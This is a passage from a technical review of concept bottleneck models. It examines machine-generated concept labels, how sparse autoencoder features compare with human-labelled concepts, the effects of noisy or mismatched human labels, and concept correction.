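Results from the other labellers fit this explanation. LLaVA, which was told the species, had a precision of 0.92 on birds. CLIP's similarity scores do not use the species, and its precision was 0.53 even with cut-offs fitted to human labels. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than any of the three, matched the crowd workers' bird labels only 74% of the time when De Santis and colleagues tested it on single images. This figure measures agreement, not precision, and the reference labels may also differ, so it is not directly comparable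 with the other two. Still, an older detector is unlikely to have done so much better from the images alone.

To settle the question, someone would have to run the detector for all 112 concepts on every bird photograph, without giving it the species, and compare the results with labels for individual birds. De Santis and colleagues removed the class lists but measured the effect on task accuracy, not on agreement with human labels.

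The answer matters for any use that depends on individual cases. If "streaks" were on the list for melanoma but not for ordinary moles, labels made this way might still agree with expert labels on average, because streaks are more common in melanomas. But they would tend to be wrong for the unusual lesions dermatologists most need to check.

### Larger and newer labellers

These labellers are arguably out of date. CLIP appeared in 2021, and LLaVA-Phi3 is small enough to run on a local machine. Debole and colleagues accept that larger models might label better, but they left them out because such methods rarely use them, because of their cost. Their later work instead improves the labels by adding a small number from experts.

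Cost is a weaker reason than it was. Asking about every concept in every Shapes3D training image takes about two million answers. At the price De Santis and colleagues paid for GPT-4.1, that would cost roughly $280 with images arranged in grids, or $7,000 with one image at a time. A newer model might also avoid some of the mistakes found here. In tests by Shi and colleagues, for instance, GPT-4o rejected most of the false descriptions that an object detector had accepted.

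The comparison has not been repeated with current models, using a fixed human vocabulary and specialist labels. GPT-4.1's agreement with crowd workers about birds is a poor guide to how well it would label streaks.

*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents LangCBM, a method in which a large VLM describes an image's visual concepts in text, and a small additional system extracts the concepts from that text and predicts the answer. The paper reports competitive concept accuracy on synthetic and real images after supervised fine-tuning, which requires examples of correct output. The result is encouraging for VLMs as concept predictors, but it does not show how accurately they label concepts without such examples.

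There is even less evidence for text. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, as part of a method for stopping classifiers from relying on irrelevant topics. GPT-4o named each film review's main concept in one word, such as "plot" or "acting", and then merged similar words into a shorter list. Seven people rated each of ten labels per dataset for how accurately it reflected the text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The average rating was 4.31 for Yelp and 3.81 for IMDB. All the Yelp ratings were above 3, compared with 70% of the IMDB ratings.

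Ten labels per dataset are too few to estimate an error rate. If a quarter of all labels were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors about 6% of the time. The raters also saw GPT-4o's answer before judging it, and they might accept "plot" for a review that they would have labelled "acting" themselves. A CBM needs labels showing whether each concept on its list is present, but Kocak and colleagues asked only for the main topic. A review that is mainly about the plot may also praise the acting.

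## Discovered features compared with human concepts

Checking discovered concepts against human labels requires first matching them to human concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on bird photographs learns a dictionary of hundreds or thousands of patterns, called features, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, corresponds to "striped belly".

The easiest way to match discovered features to a human concept is to compare words. A language model describes each feature from the examples that activate it, and a search finds the descriptions closest to the concept's name. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for an open-weight language model. Searching for "fox" consistently returned features for Fox News. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily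 on the quality of the automatic descriptions.

Comparing activations with human labels is more reliable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. It uses the bird photographs with all 312 attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

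### Matching features to a concept

Klotz and colleagues count a feature as on when its activation is above zero and off otherwise. For each human concept, they then find the feature whose on/off values best match the labels, measured by F1.

A single feature may cover only part of a concept, so small groups of features are also matched to one concept. In an invented example with six images, people have marked "striped belly" as present in images 1 to 4 and absent from images 5 and 6, and the SAE has three features.

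| Feature | On for images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| C | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

One-to-one matching picks A, which has the highest F1 but is also on for image 5, a bird with a spotted belly. The group method uses F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

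F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

It then builds the group one feature at a time:

1. Choose the feature with the highest F0.5, which is B. This covers images 1 to 3 and leaves image 4.
2. Score all the features again, treating image 4 as the only positive. A gets 0.24 because it is also on for four other images, B gets 0 and C gets 1, so C joins the group.
3. Count the concept as present whenever B or C is on. F1 for the group rises from 0.86 to 1.
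4. Stop when another feature would not raise F1, or when the group reaches a set limit, normally three.

The second step counts as errors any images that the group already covers, so it favours a feature that adds something new over a near-copy of B.

Because the third step joins features with "or", the method can reassemble a concept that the SAE has divided into kinds, such as striped bellies seen from the side and from the front. It cannot build "striped belly" from a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, because "stripes or belly" describes far more birds. Klotz and colleagues give this pair as an example of a divided concept, so their scores may be too low for some SAEs.

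Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance. The evaluation corrects for this by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets with the same procedure.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match "striped belly" because it responds to something that often appears with striped bellies, such as a certain kind of branch. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images, for example with the breast changed from solid to spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. People checked every scene pair, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A later blind check rejected about 11% of a sample of the unflagged bird pairs.

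The test score, called TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the group of features matched to the attribute that the edit adds. Switching on counts as 1, switching off as −1 and no change as 0. Δ_rem is the same average for the attribute that the edit removes. The score is Δ_add minus Δ_rem, with a maximum of 2. Suppose ten edits turn a solid belly into a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in six pairs and off in one, so Δ_add is 0.5. The "solid" group switches off in four and on in one, so Δ_rem is −0.3 and the score is 0.8. The scene edits only remove objects, so their maximum score is 1.

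Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained ones on both the matching score and TAPAScore, which fell almost to zero without training. Three existing measures separated them less well. The MonoSemanticity score, which rates how similar a feature's activating images are to each other, hardly changed. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which tests how well features predict attributes, showed the difference on scenes but not on birds. A third measure, of how well an SAE preserves which images are close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The two monosemanticity scores were meant for single features, and Klotz and colleagues averaged them across features to rate a whole SAE.

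Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar weakness in the usual measures for language-model SAEs. They fixed part of each SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. On how well automatic descriptions fit their features, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. On making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. An SAE with random dictionary vectors can still learn when to activate them, so it is a harder baseline to beat than an untrained one. The measures used by Klotz and colleagues have passed only the easier check, against an untrained SAE and random activations.

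They also compared the SAEs with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one concept each from the network's activations. On the bird attributes, every type of SAE matched the human labels much less closely than probes on the same CLIP vectors did. So the vectors contain information about the attributes that neither single SAE features nor small groups of them isolate.

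Larger dictionaries did not reliably help. The TopK SAE, a common type, keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each image, here 32. On birds with CLIP, its matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, three of the four types of SAE eventually responded worse to the edits as their dictionaries grew, although their matching scores had risen or levelled off. The declines were milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

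Klotz and colleagues also checked whether an edit disturbed features matched to attributes it was supposed to leave alone. On average, 12% of these features switched on or off in the scenes and 21% in the bird photographs. They consider these rates low, and imperfect edits may explain some of the switching. But a clinician would be unlikely to trust a model if changing one sign of melanoma in an image affected whether it detected a fifth of the others.

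### Splitting, absorption and merging

In feature splitting, an SAE divides one human concept among several features, as with B and C above. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per concept, about half of the bird attributes needed more than five. To remove "striped belly" in a CBM built on such features, a person would have to find and correct every feature that the concept is split among.

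Absorption makes a general feature miss some cases that have their own, more specific feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature for words that start with L, which may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this because, if the dictionary vector for "lion" already includes the direction for "starts with L", the SAE can represent the word with one active feature instead of two. In a skin-lesion model, a "streaks" feature could work well on most lesions but stay off for a distinctive kind of streak that has its own feature, and someone who tested it only on typical examples would not notice.

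Merging, also called feature composition, combines concepts that often occur together into one feature. In Klotz and colleagues' SAE with 2,048 features, the feature that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis images, one of which had no visible ball. The sparsity penalty can encourage merging, as in the earlier example of streaks and dots. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

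Some researchers try to reduce these problems by arranging features in a hierarchy, with "tennis" above "tennis racket". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) tested six types of SAE on three image encoders. With CLIP, most of the hierarchies had only two levels, and one type of SAE produced none. In another type, with a hierarchy built into its design, parent and child features activated together more consistently, but the child features were usually no more specific than their parents.

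Grandien and colleagues also found a gradual form of absorption. When a general feature and a specific one were both active, the general one was often weaker when the specific one was stronger. If a "tennis" feature weakens as the evidence for a racket gets stronger, its activation is a poor measure of how much an image has to do with tennis. A CBM that multiplies this activation by a weight would then give the feature the least influence in the clearest images of tennis.

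The best hierarchies contained sensible groups, such as chickens divided into roosters, hens and eggs, but also a feature for "pool" that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which places dissimilar images close together if their captions share a word. The feature may describe CLIP accurately, but a reader who saw "pool" in an explanation would probably think of only one meaning.

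### Different runs find different features

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted two features as shared if both methods paired them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

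Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in an SAE appeared in none of the others. Features found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had accurate descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss concepts that a person would understand.

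Overlap also depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with TopK than with an older design that uses the ‖h‖₁ penalty described earlier. They also found that overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the features had a strict match in it. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

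Ghosh and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features add little to reconstruction and fall into small groups that span the same space in every run. With the rotated lesion concepts, a and b, one run might return streaks and dots while another returns the two mixtures, although both have found the same plane. The instability would then come from the choice of axes, not from the SAE fitting noise. That choice still matters, though, to someone who wants a feature that means "streaks".

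Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore find the right features under favourable conditions, but we can't tell from its reconstruction score whether it has.

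Naming the features adds another source of error. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the results of Rao and colleagues, who name each SAE feature after the closest word. The new results supported the main ideas, though less strongly than the original paper did, and many active features did not fit their assigned words. Byrman and colleagues improved the match between features and words, but task accuracy fell slightly.

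### SAE features and supervised probes

For anyone who has some labels, a probe is the obvious alternative to discovered features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both in language models, on 500 concepts taken from the automatically generated names of existing SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained each concept, and the language models under test wrote ordinary responses as negative examples. Each supervised method had 144 training examples per concept. The last column gives the average area under the ROC curve on new passages, where 0.5 is guessing.

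| Method | Use of labelled examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | Training | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Training | 0.940 |
| Best SAE feature according to the labels | Choosing a feature | 0.917 |
| Word counts, ignoring the language model's activations | Training | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with the concept's automatic name | None | 0.695 |

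Using labels to choose a feature closes most of the gap, so the SAEs often had a useful feature under a different name. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic names explain part of the low score. However, even the features chosen with labels barely outperform counting words.

The labels in this test came from the way the passages were generated, not from human annotators. The result favours labelled examples over discovery, but it does not show that people have to provide the labels.

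*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave SAEs a better chance by training probes on groups of up to 128 features. It compared these probes with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline ran on the front page. If SAE features are close to real concepts, they should help most when training examples are few, unbalanced or mislabelled. On average, the SAE probes did not improve performance in any of these conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

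SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training data. One task was to detect mentions of a living room. Of the eight features that best separated the training examples, one responded to living rooms and another responded to materials for scientific experiments, according to its automatically generated description. Using only the most relevant feature improved performance on the changed test examples for this task but reduced it on another task.

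Tests with known features support the same conclusion. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes detected the more common features in artificial data with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained with concept labels to align their features with known concepts. Both reconstructed the activations well, but the features of the SAEs trained with labels detected the concepts better.

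The most favourable recent result for SAEs also relies on human labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the topic tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Wu and colleagues had found that SAE features were poor at steering, which means changing an activation to make the model write about a concept. With features chosen and named from the tags, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, but not as well as prompting the model. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best feature-tag pairs and screened out features with little effect on the model's output. They showed that an SAE contains some features whose effects match their names, but a CBM needs more than that if its user wants a particular list of concepts.

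### Features with no human counterpart

An SAE feature can match human labels poorly because the labels are wrong or incomplete. In one of Klotz and colleagues' examples, a feature group matched to "striped breast" picked out a bird with a visibly striped breast that the annotators had marked as not striped. Annotators also record only what is on their list, so if nobody labelled rulers in photographs of skin lesions, a feature that detects rulers perfectly will count as unmatched. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features capture backgrounds or simple visual patterns that the network uses.

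A stronger argument for discovery, which motivates Rao and colleagues' method, is that CLIP may be unable to detect the concepts people specify. An explanation that used those concepts would then not describe what the network had recognised.

The argument is convincing for someone exploring an unfamiliar model, such as an auditor who does not yet suspect that the model relies on rulers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend SAEs for this kind of use in their paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

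But the lack of a human counterpart is not evidence that a feature accurately describes the model. Because their runs differed, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. To support the claim that a model uses a ruler feature, someone would have to change the feature inside the network and see whether the diagnosis changes as expected. Finding the feature again in several runs would also help.

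The argument does not help a clinician who wants to correct "streaks". She needs a score that responds to streaks and little else, even if the network divides lesions differently.

It also fails for an auditor who has to rule out a specific concept. Klotz and colleagues' SAE had no good feature for purple underparts, which are rare in the bird photographs. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed purple underparts. If a dataset contains few patients with dark skin, an SAE might likewise have no feature for skin tone, even though the network's activations contain enough information to predict it. An auditor who searched only the SAE's features could wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use skin tone. A probe trained on images labelled for skin tone could detect this information, and the auditor could then test whether the classifier uses it.

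## Noisy labels and mismatched definitions

People who label concepts make mistakes, leave questions unanswered and disagree about what a concept means, so a machine label that differs from a human one is not necessarily wrong. Anyone who favours annotation-free concepts can therefore object that human labels are not a gold standard.

### Defects in human labels

Skirzyński and colleagues looked for problems in the concept labels of the ten datasets that papers on CBMs use most often.

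| Dataset | Errors or uncertain labels | Missing labels | Subjective concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs (CUB-200) | yes | yes | yes |
| Animal photographs (AwA2) | yes | yes | no |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | yes | no | yes |
| Skin conditions (SkinCon) | yes | no | yes |
| Skin lesions (Derm7pt) | no | no | yes |
| Skin lesions (PH2) | no | no | yes |
| Chest x-rays (CheXpert) | yes | yes | yes |
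| Knee x-rays (OAI) | could not check | yes | no |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | yes | yes | yes |
| Textures (DTD) | no | no | yes |

Every dataset has at least one of these problems. All three dermatology datasets have subjective concepts, which makes it hard to treat expert labels as the truth. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a lesion has a certain pattern, no machine label can match both.

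Plain mistakes are common too. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, cite a study by Luccioni and Rolnick that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal images in ImageNet's validation set. Penaloza and colleagues expect concept labels to be worse. They also point out that training can make a correct label wrong, because developers usually crop images at random. If a crop cuts off a bird's tail, the image still carries the label for the tail's pattern.

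Researchers who use the bird photographs usually set each concept label by a majority vote within the species, as Koh and colleagues did. This corrects scattered mistakes well. If 59 photographs of a species all show a yellow belly, and workers have a one-in-four chance of misjudging each one independently, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

But the vote also introduces errors, because the cleaned labels depend only on the species. A bird that faces away from the camera still gets a label for its belly, and if most photographs of a species show males, the females get the males' colours. Penaloza and colleagues note that the labels in the bird and AwA2 datasets may not match what an individual image shows. Machine labels from VLG-CBM have a similar fault, because the detector checks each image only for the concepts listed for its class.

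### Adding errors on purpose

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how much wrong labels matter by adding errors to the bird dataset and to AwA2, which has 85 attributes for 50 kinds of animal. They flipped each concept label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability and trained CBMs on the result. They also added errors to the species labels, but errors in the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as errors in both.

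| Labels flipped | Birds: concept accuracy, task accuracy | AwA2: concept accuracy, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5%, 74.3% | 78.5%, 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6%, 50.4% | 78.1%, 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4%, 4.0% | 75.3%, 41.9% |

On bird photographs, flipping 40% of the labels lowered concept accuracy by only 11 points, to 85.4%, but the model could hardly identify any species. One reason is that it got about 16 concepts wrong per photograph, compared with 4 before. Another is that the errors fell on the concepts that mattered most.

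Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy drops by more than the average. About 23% of the bird concepts were susceptible. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model's accuracy was 40% on these concepts, which is worse than chance, and 99% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible.

They suggest that noise makes rare concepts especially hard to learn. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 photographs show a concept. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves 60 of those 100 photographs labeled "present", but also gives that label to 360 of the other 900, so only one "present" label in seven is correct. A model trained on these labels may learn to answer "absent" almost every time. That would explain why its accuracy is worse than chance on some concepts and nearly perfect on others.

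The noise also damaged the final classifier. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was one of the most important concepts in the model trained on clean labels but had very little weight in the model trained with 40% of the labels flipped. Even with all 112 concepts set to their correct values, the noisy model identified only 53.1% of the birds, while the clean model identified 99.8%.

Their remedy combines a different training method with human corrections. The training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. A person then corrects the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% of the labels flipped, the training method alone raised task accuracy on birds from 50.4% to 54.2%, and adding ten corrections per photograph raised it to 85.1%. With 40% flipped, the same combination reached only 12.4%. The remedy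 therefore works for moderate noise, and most of the gain comes from a person who knows the right answers.

Penaloza and colleagues change the loss instead. The usual concept loss, binary cross-entropy, pushes the model's score towards the label on every example. Their method, concept preference optimisation, samples a value for the concept from the model's predicted probability and updates the model only if this value differs from the label. If the model gives the label a probability of π, the push from binary cross-entropy has size 1 − π, while the push from their method averages (1 − π)². For π = 0.9, this is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and for π = 0.2 it is 0.64 instead of 0.8.

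Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels influence the model less under their new loss than under the usual one. However, the new loss also weakens the influence of correct labels, so the proof does not explain why the method would be more robust. Their experiments are better evidence. When they flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random, CBMs trained with the usual loss got clearly worse on images of birds and celebrity faces, and the new loss prevented much of the damage.

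They also tested errors that people might make. In one test, they flipped 10% of the labels that the bird annotators had rated most certain and up to 40% of those rated least certain. In another, they changed labels within a group of related concepts, for example from red wings to brown wings. The table gives task accuracy on birds, then the average area under the ROC curve for the concepts.

| Training labels | Usual loss | New loss |
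|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.3%, 0.94 | 80.0%, 0.95 |
| Flipped according to the annotator's certainty | 73.3%, 0.88 | 79.3%, 0.91 |
| 20% of concept groups changed | 71.9%, 0.85 | 79.3%, 0.89 |
| 40% of concept groups changed | 68.2%, 0.65 | 78.0%, 0.70 |

The new loss also helped when the labels were unchanged, possibly because they already contained errors.

In the last row, the concept scores are not much better than guesses, yet task accuracy with the usual loss has fallen by only seven points. Leakage likely explains this, since Penaloza and colleagues trained both parts of the model together.

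Another response to unreliable concept scores is to let the model return no answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives each class a prototype, which lists the concepts an example of that class should have. The model adds up the differences between an image's concept scores and each prototype, and returns every class whose total is below a limit set on held-out examples, or no class if every total is too high. This can catch a photograph whose concept scores fit no species. But if hairs on a lesion produce a high score for streaks, the scores may look like those of an ordinary melanoma, and the model will return a class as usual.

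### Why the kind of error matters

A vision-language model's mistakes usually follow a pattern, unlike the random label flips that are convenient for experiments. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when wrong labels lead a model to learn the wrong concept.

Suppose the concept predictor is a single linear layer on top of a network whose weights are fixed. Its score for an image is s = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + …, where each aⱼ is one of the network's activations, and training chooses the weights θⱼ. Let m be the machine's label for the image and t the true label. For a squared-error loss, the argument has three steps:

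1. Training on the machine labels ends when the average of (s − m) × aⱼ over all images is zero for every activation.
2. The same weights would also be the best ones for the true labels if the average of (s − t) × aⱼ were zero.
3. Since s − t = (s − m) + (m − t), and step 1 makes the first part average to zero, only the average of (m − t) × aⱼ remains.

The model therefore learns the right concept if the labelling error, multiplied by each activation, averages to zero. This is true when there are no errors or when the errors are unrelated to anything the network detects. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the condition for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Label-free CBM's cubed similarity loss is outside that family, so the condition is only a guide for that method.

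One of their examples is a model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Here is an invented set of four photographs, with an activation w that is 1 when there is water:

| Photograph | w | True label for "boat" | Machine label | Error × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat on a trailer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

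The last column averages 0.25, so training gives water too much weight, and the boat score becomes partly a score for water. Adding more photographs with the same mistakes would not help. If the machine had instead missed the boat on the lake and labeled the empty lake as having one, the errors of −1 and +1 would cancel and would not shift the weight for water.

Random flips do not quite meet the condition, because flipping the label of a photograph with a boat always marks the boat as absent. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, photographs with boats have an average label of 0.75 and those without have an average of 0.25. A model that learns these averages gives less extreme scores, but it still scores photographs with boats above 0.5 and the rest below it.

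### Testing the condition on images with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts are known. They trained CBMs on concept labels from several sources and measured how often the predicted concepts were right. They then tried two final classifiers, one trained on the model's own concept scores and the other a fixed rule that gives the right answer when the concepts are right. Random guessing would be right for 1 image in 36, an accuracy of about 0.03.

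| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, another model that can match images with text | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The first model still got nearly every concept right when a quarter of its training labels were wrong. The models trained on machine labels did much worse. The learned classifier hides this difference, as it does with random projections.

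Grounding DINO gets 85% of the concepts right, yet the correct rule does little better than guessing when applied to its labels, probably because each concept is absent from most images. Schmalwasser and colleagues do not report how common the concepts are, but they observe that the detector often misses concepts that are present. They attribute this to its training on natural images, which look nothing like geometric shapes on a white background.

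This could happen, for example, in an invented dataset where every image shows one of six colours and one of six shapes, giving 12 concepts and 36 possible objects. A model that always answers "absent" gets 10 of the 12 concepts right, or 83%. But it describes every object the same way, so even the correct rule for identifying objects from their concepts can identify only 1 in 36.

CLIP and DINOv3 had much lower concept accuracy but did far better with the correct rule. This may be because the rule only needs the right colour to score higher than the other colours, while concept accuracy also requires each score to be on the right side of a cut-off.

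Random label errors are less harmful than systematic ones, but they are harmless only when there is enough data for the concept and the model is simple. They cancel only on average, over many images, and only if the model cannot fit them one by one. This could explain why the first row seems to conflict with the results of Park and colleagues, whose models performed much worse with random flips. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one linear layer for simple drawings, while Park and colleagues trained a deep network, which can memorise individual wrong labels, on a few thousand photographs with many rare concepts.

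Elements may exaggerate the problem for machine labels, because its drawings are so unlike photographs, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also examined the first 50 bird concepts. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with the network's activations, while random flips showed no more correlation than expected by chance. However, the test counts every disagreement with the human labels as a machine error. If it used the cleaned labels, some of the systematic errors could be in the human labels instead. For example, a machine that correctly reports no visible yellow belly on a bird facing away would be counted as wrong.

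### A measure that ranks the worst labeller first

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose using these correlations to compare labellers, since a low correlation suggests that the errors are random. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they conclude that Grounding DINO is the preferred labeller by this criterion. But with the correct rule, Grounding DINO did by far the worst, and DINOv3, which has the highest correlation, did the best.

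The three values are too close together to support much of a ranking. Correlation also doesn't directly measure the condition for learning the right concept, which depends on the average of error times activation. That average grows as errors become more common, but a correlation is rescaled, so it can be low even when there are many errors.

For example, a labeller that always answers "absent" has an error of −1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. This error has the same correlation with an activation as the concept itself, but with the opposite sign. If the activation responds only weakly to the concept, the correlation is weak too, and this useless labeller gets a good result.

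Schmalwasser and colleagues say that errors must be both large and correlated to cause harm, so the measure should not be used alone. But calculating either their size or their correlation requires true concept labels. A developer who has some of these labels would learn more by checking what share of the images showing each concept the labeller finds.

### The same word, different images

A model can also learn the wrong concept when every label is correct. Post-hoc CBMs can borrow labelled images from another dataset, where a concept such as "striped" may look different. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements by learning each concept from four sets of correctly labelled images and applying it to images of single objects.

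| Images used to learn the concept | Concept accuracy on similar images | Concept accuracy on the task images | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

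A developer who trained a "striped" concept on abstract patterns and tested it on more of them would find it 98% accurate. But on the task images, the correct rule would be right only 21% of the time. In all four cases, a learned final classifier was still right every time.

In the second row, the rule works almost perfectly even though 30% of the concept predictions are wrong. The learned directions in the network's activations nearly matched the correct ones (cosine similarity 0.97), so the scores probably just needed a different cut-off. For the abstract patterns, the similarity was only 0.47, and changing the cut-off would not be enough.

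To predict such failures without concept labels for the task images, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from research on adapting models to new data:

error on the task images ≤ error on the borrowed images + d/2 + Ω + λ

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω accounts for the limited number of examples, and λ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both sets. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell which set an image comes from. If its error rate is ε, then d is about 2(1 − 2ε), which ranges from 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) to 2 when it is always right (ε = 0).

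In that last case the formula adds 1 to the error, and since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative. The estimate is more useful for comparing datasets. Across pairs of the Elements sets, its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9. For comparisons of the bird photographs with Broden, a labelled dataset often used for borrowed concepts, it was above 0.85. A developer could use d to choose which dataset to borrow from. A large value is only a warning, however, because the images may differ in ways that do not affect the concept.

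The method assumes that λ is small, which requires the concept to have the same definition in both datasets. To compare the birds with Broden, Schmalwasser and colleagues had to match the two datasets' vocabularies. They paired "bill" with "beak", which mean the same thing, but also "upperparts" with "body". A bird with a grey back and a white belly has grey upperparts, but its body is both grey and white. A classifier that distinguishes the two datasets would not reveal this mismatch, because it uses only the images, not the definitions.

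### Concepts at the wrong level of detail

"Body" is too broad to replace "upperparts", but a concept can also be too narrow. In Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark of invented robots, a robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointy or flat. Annotators who had seen only six of the ten foot shapes would list those six as separate concepts. A robot with a new kind of pointy foot would then be correctly labeled "absent" for all six, but the labels would not record that its feet are pointy.

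This mistake is in the vocabulary, so a person and a language model can both make it. Measuring concept accuracy will not reveal it, because the human labels use the same list. Someone has to notice that the six concepts are examples of two broader ones, "pointy" and "flat", which the list should have contained.

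## What happens when people correct the concepts

When a CBM gets a concept wrong, a person can correct that concept and get a better answer, which an ordinary black box does not allow. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts cut the error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their model had learned its concepts from human labels. If annotation-free concepts can replace those labels, correcting these concepts should also improve the model's answers.

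In these experiments, a program usually makes the corrections instead of a person. It replaces the model's prediction for a concept with the recorded value, so the results show what someone who never makes a mistake could achieve.

### A task with a known rule

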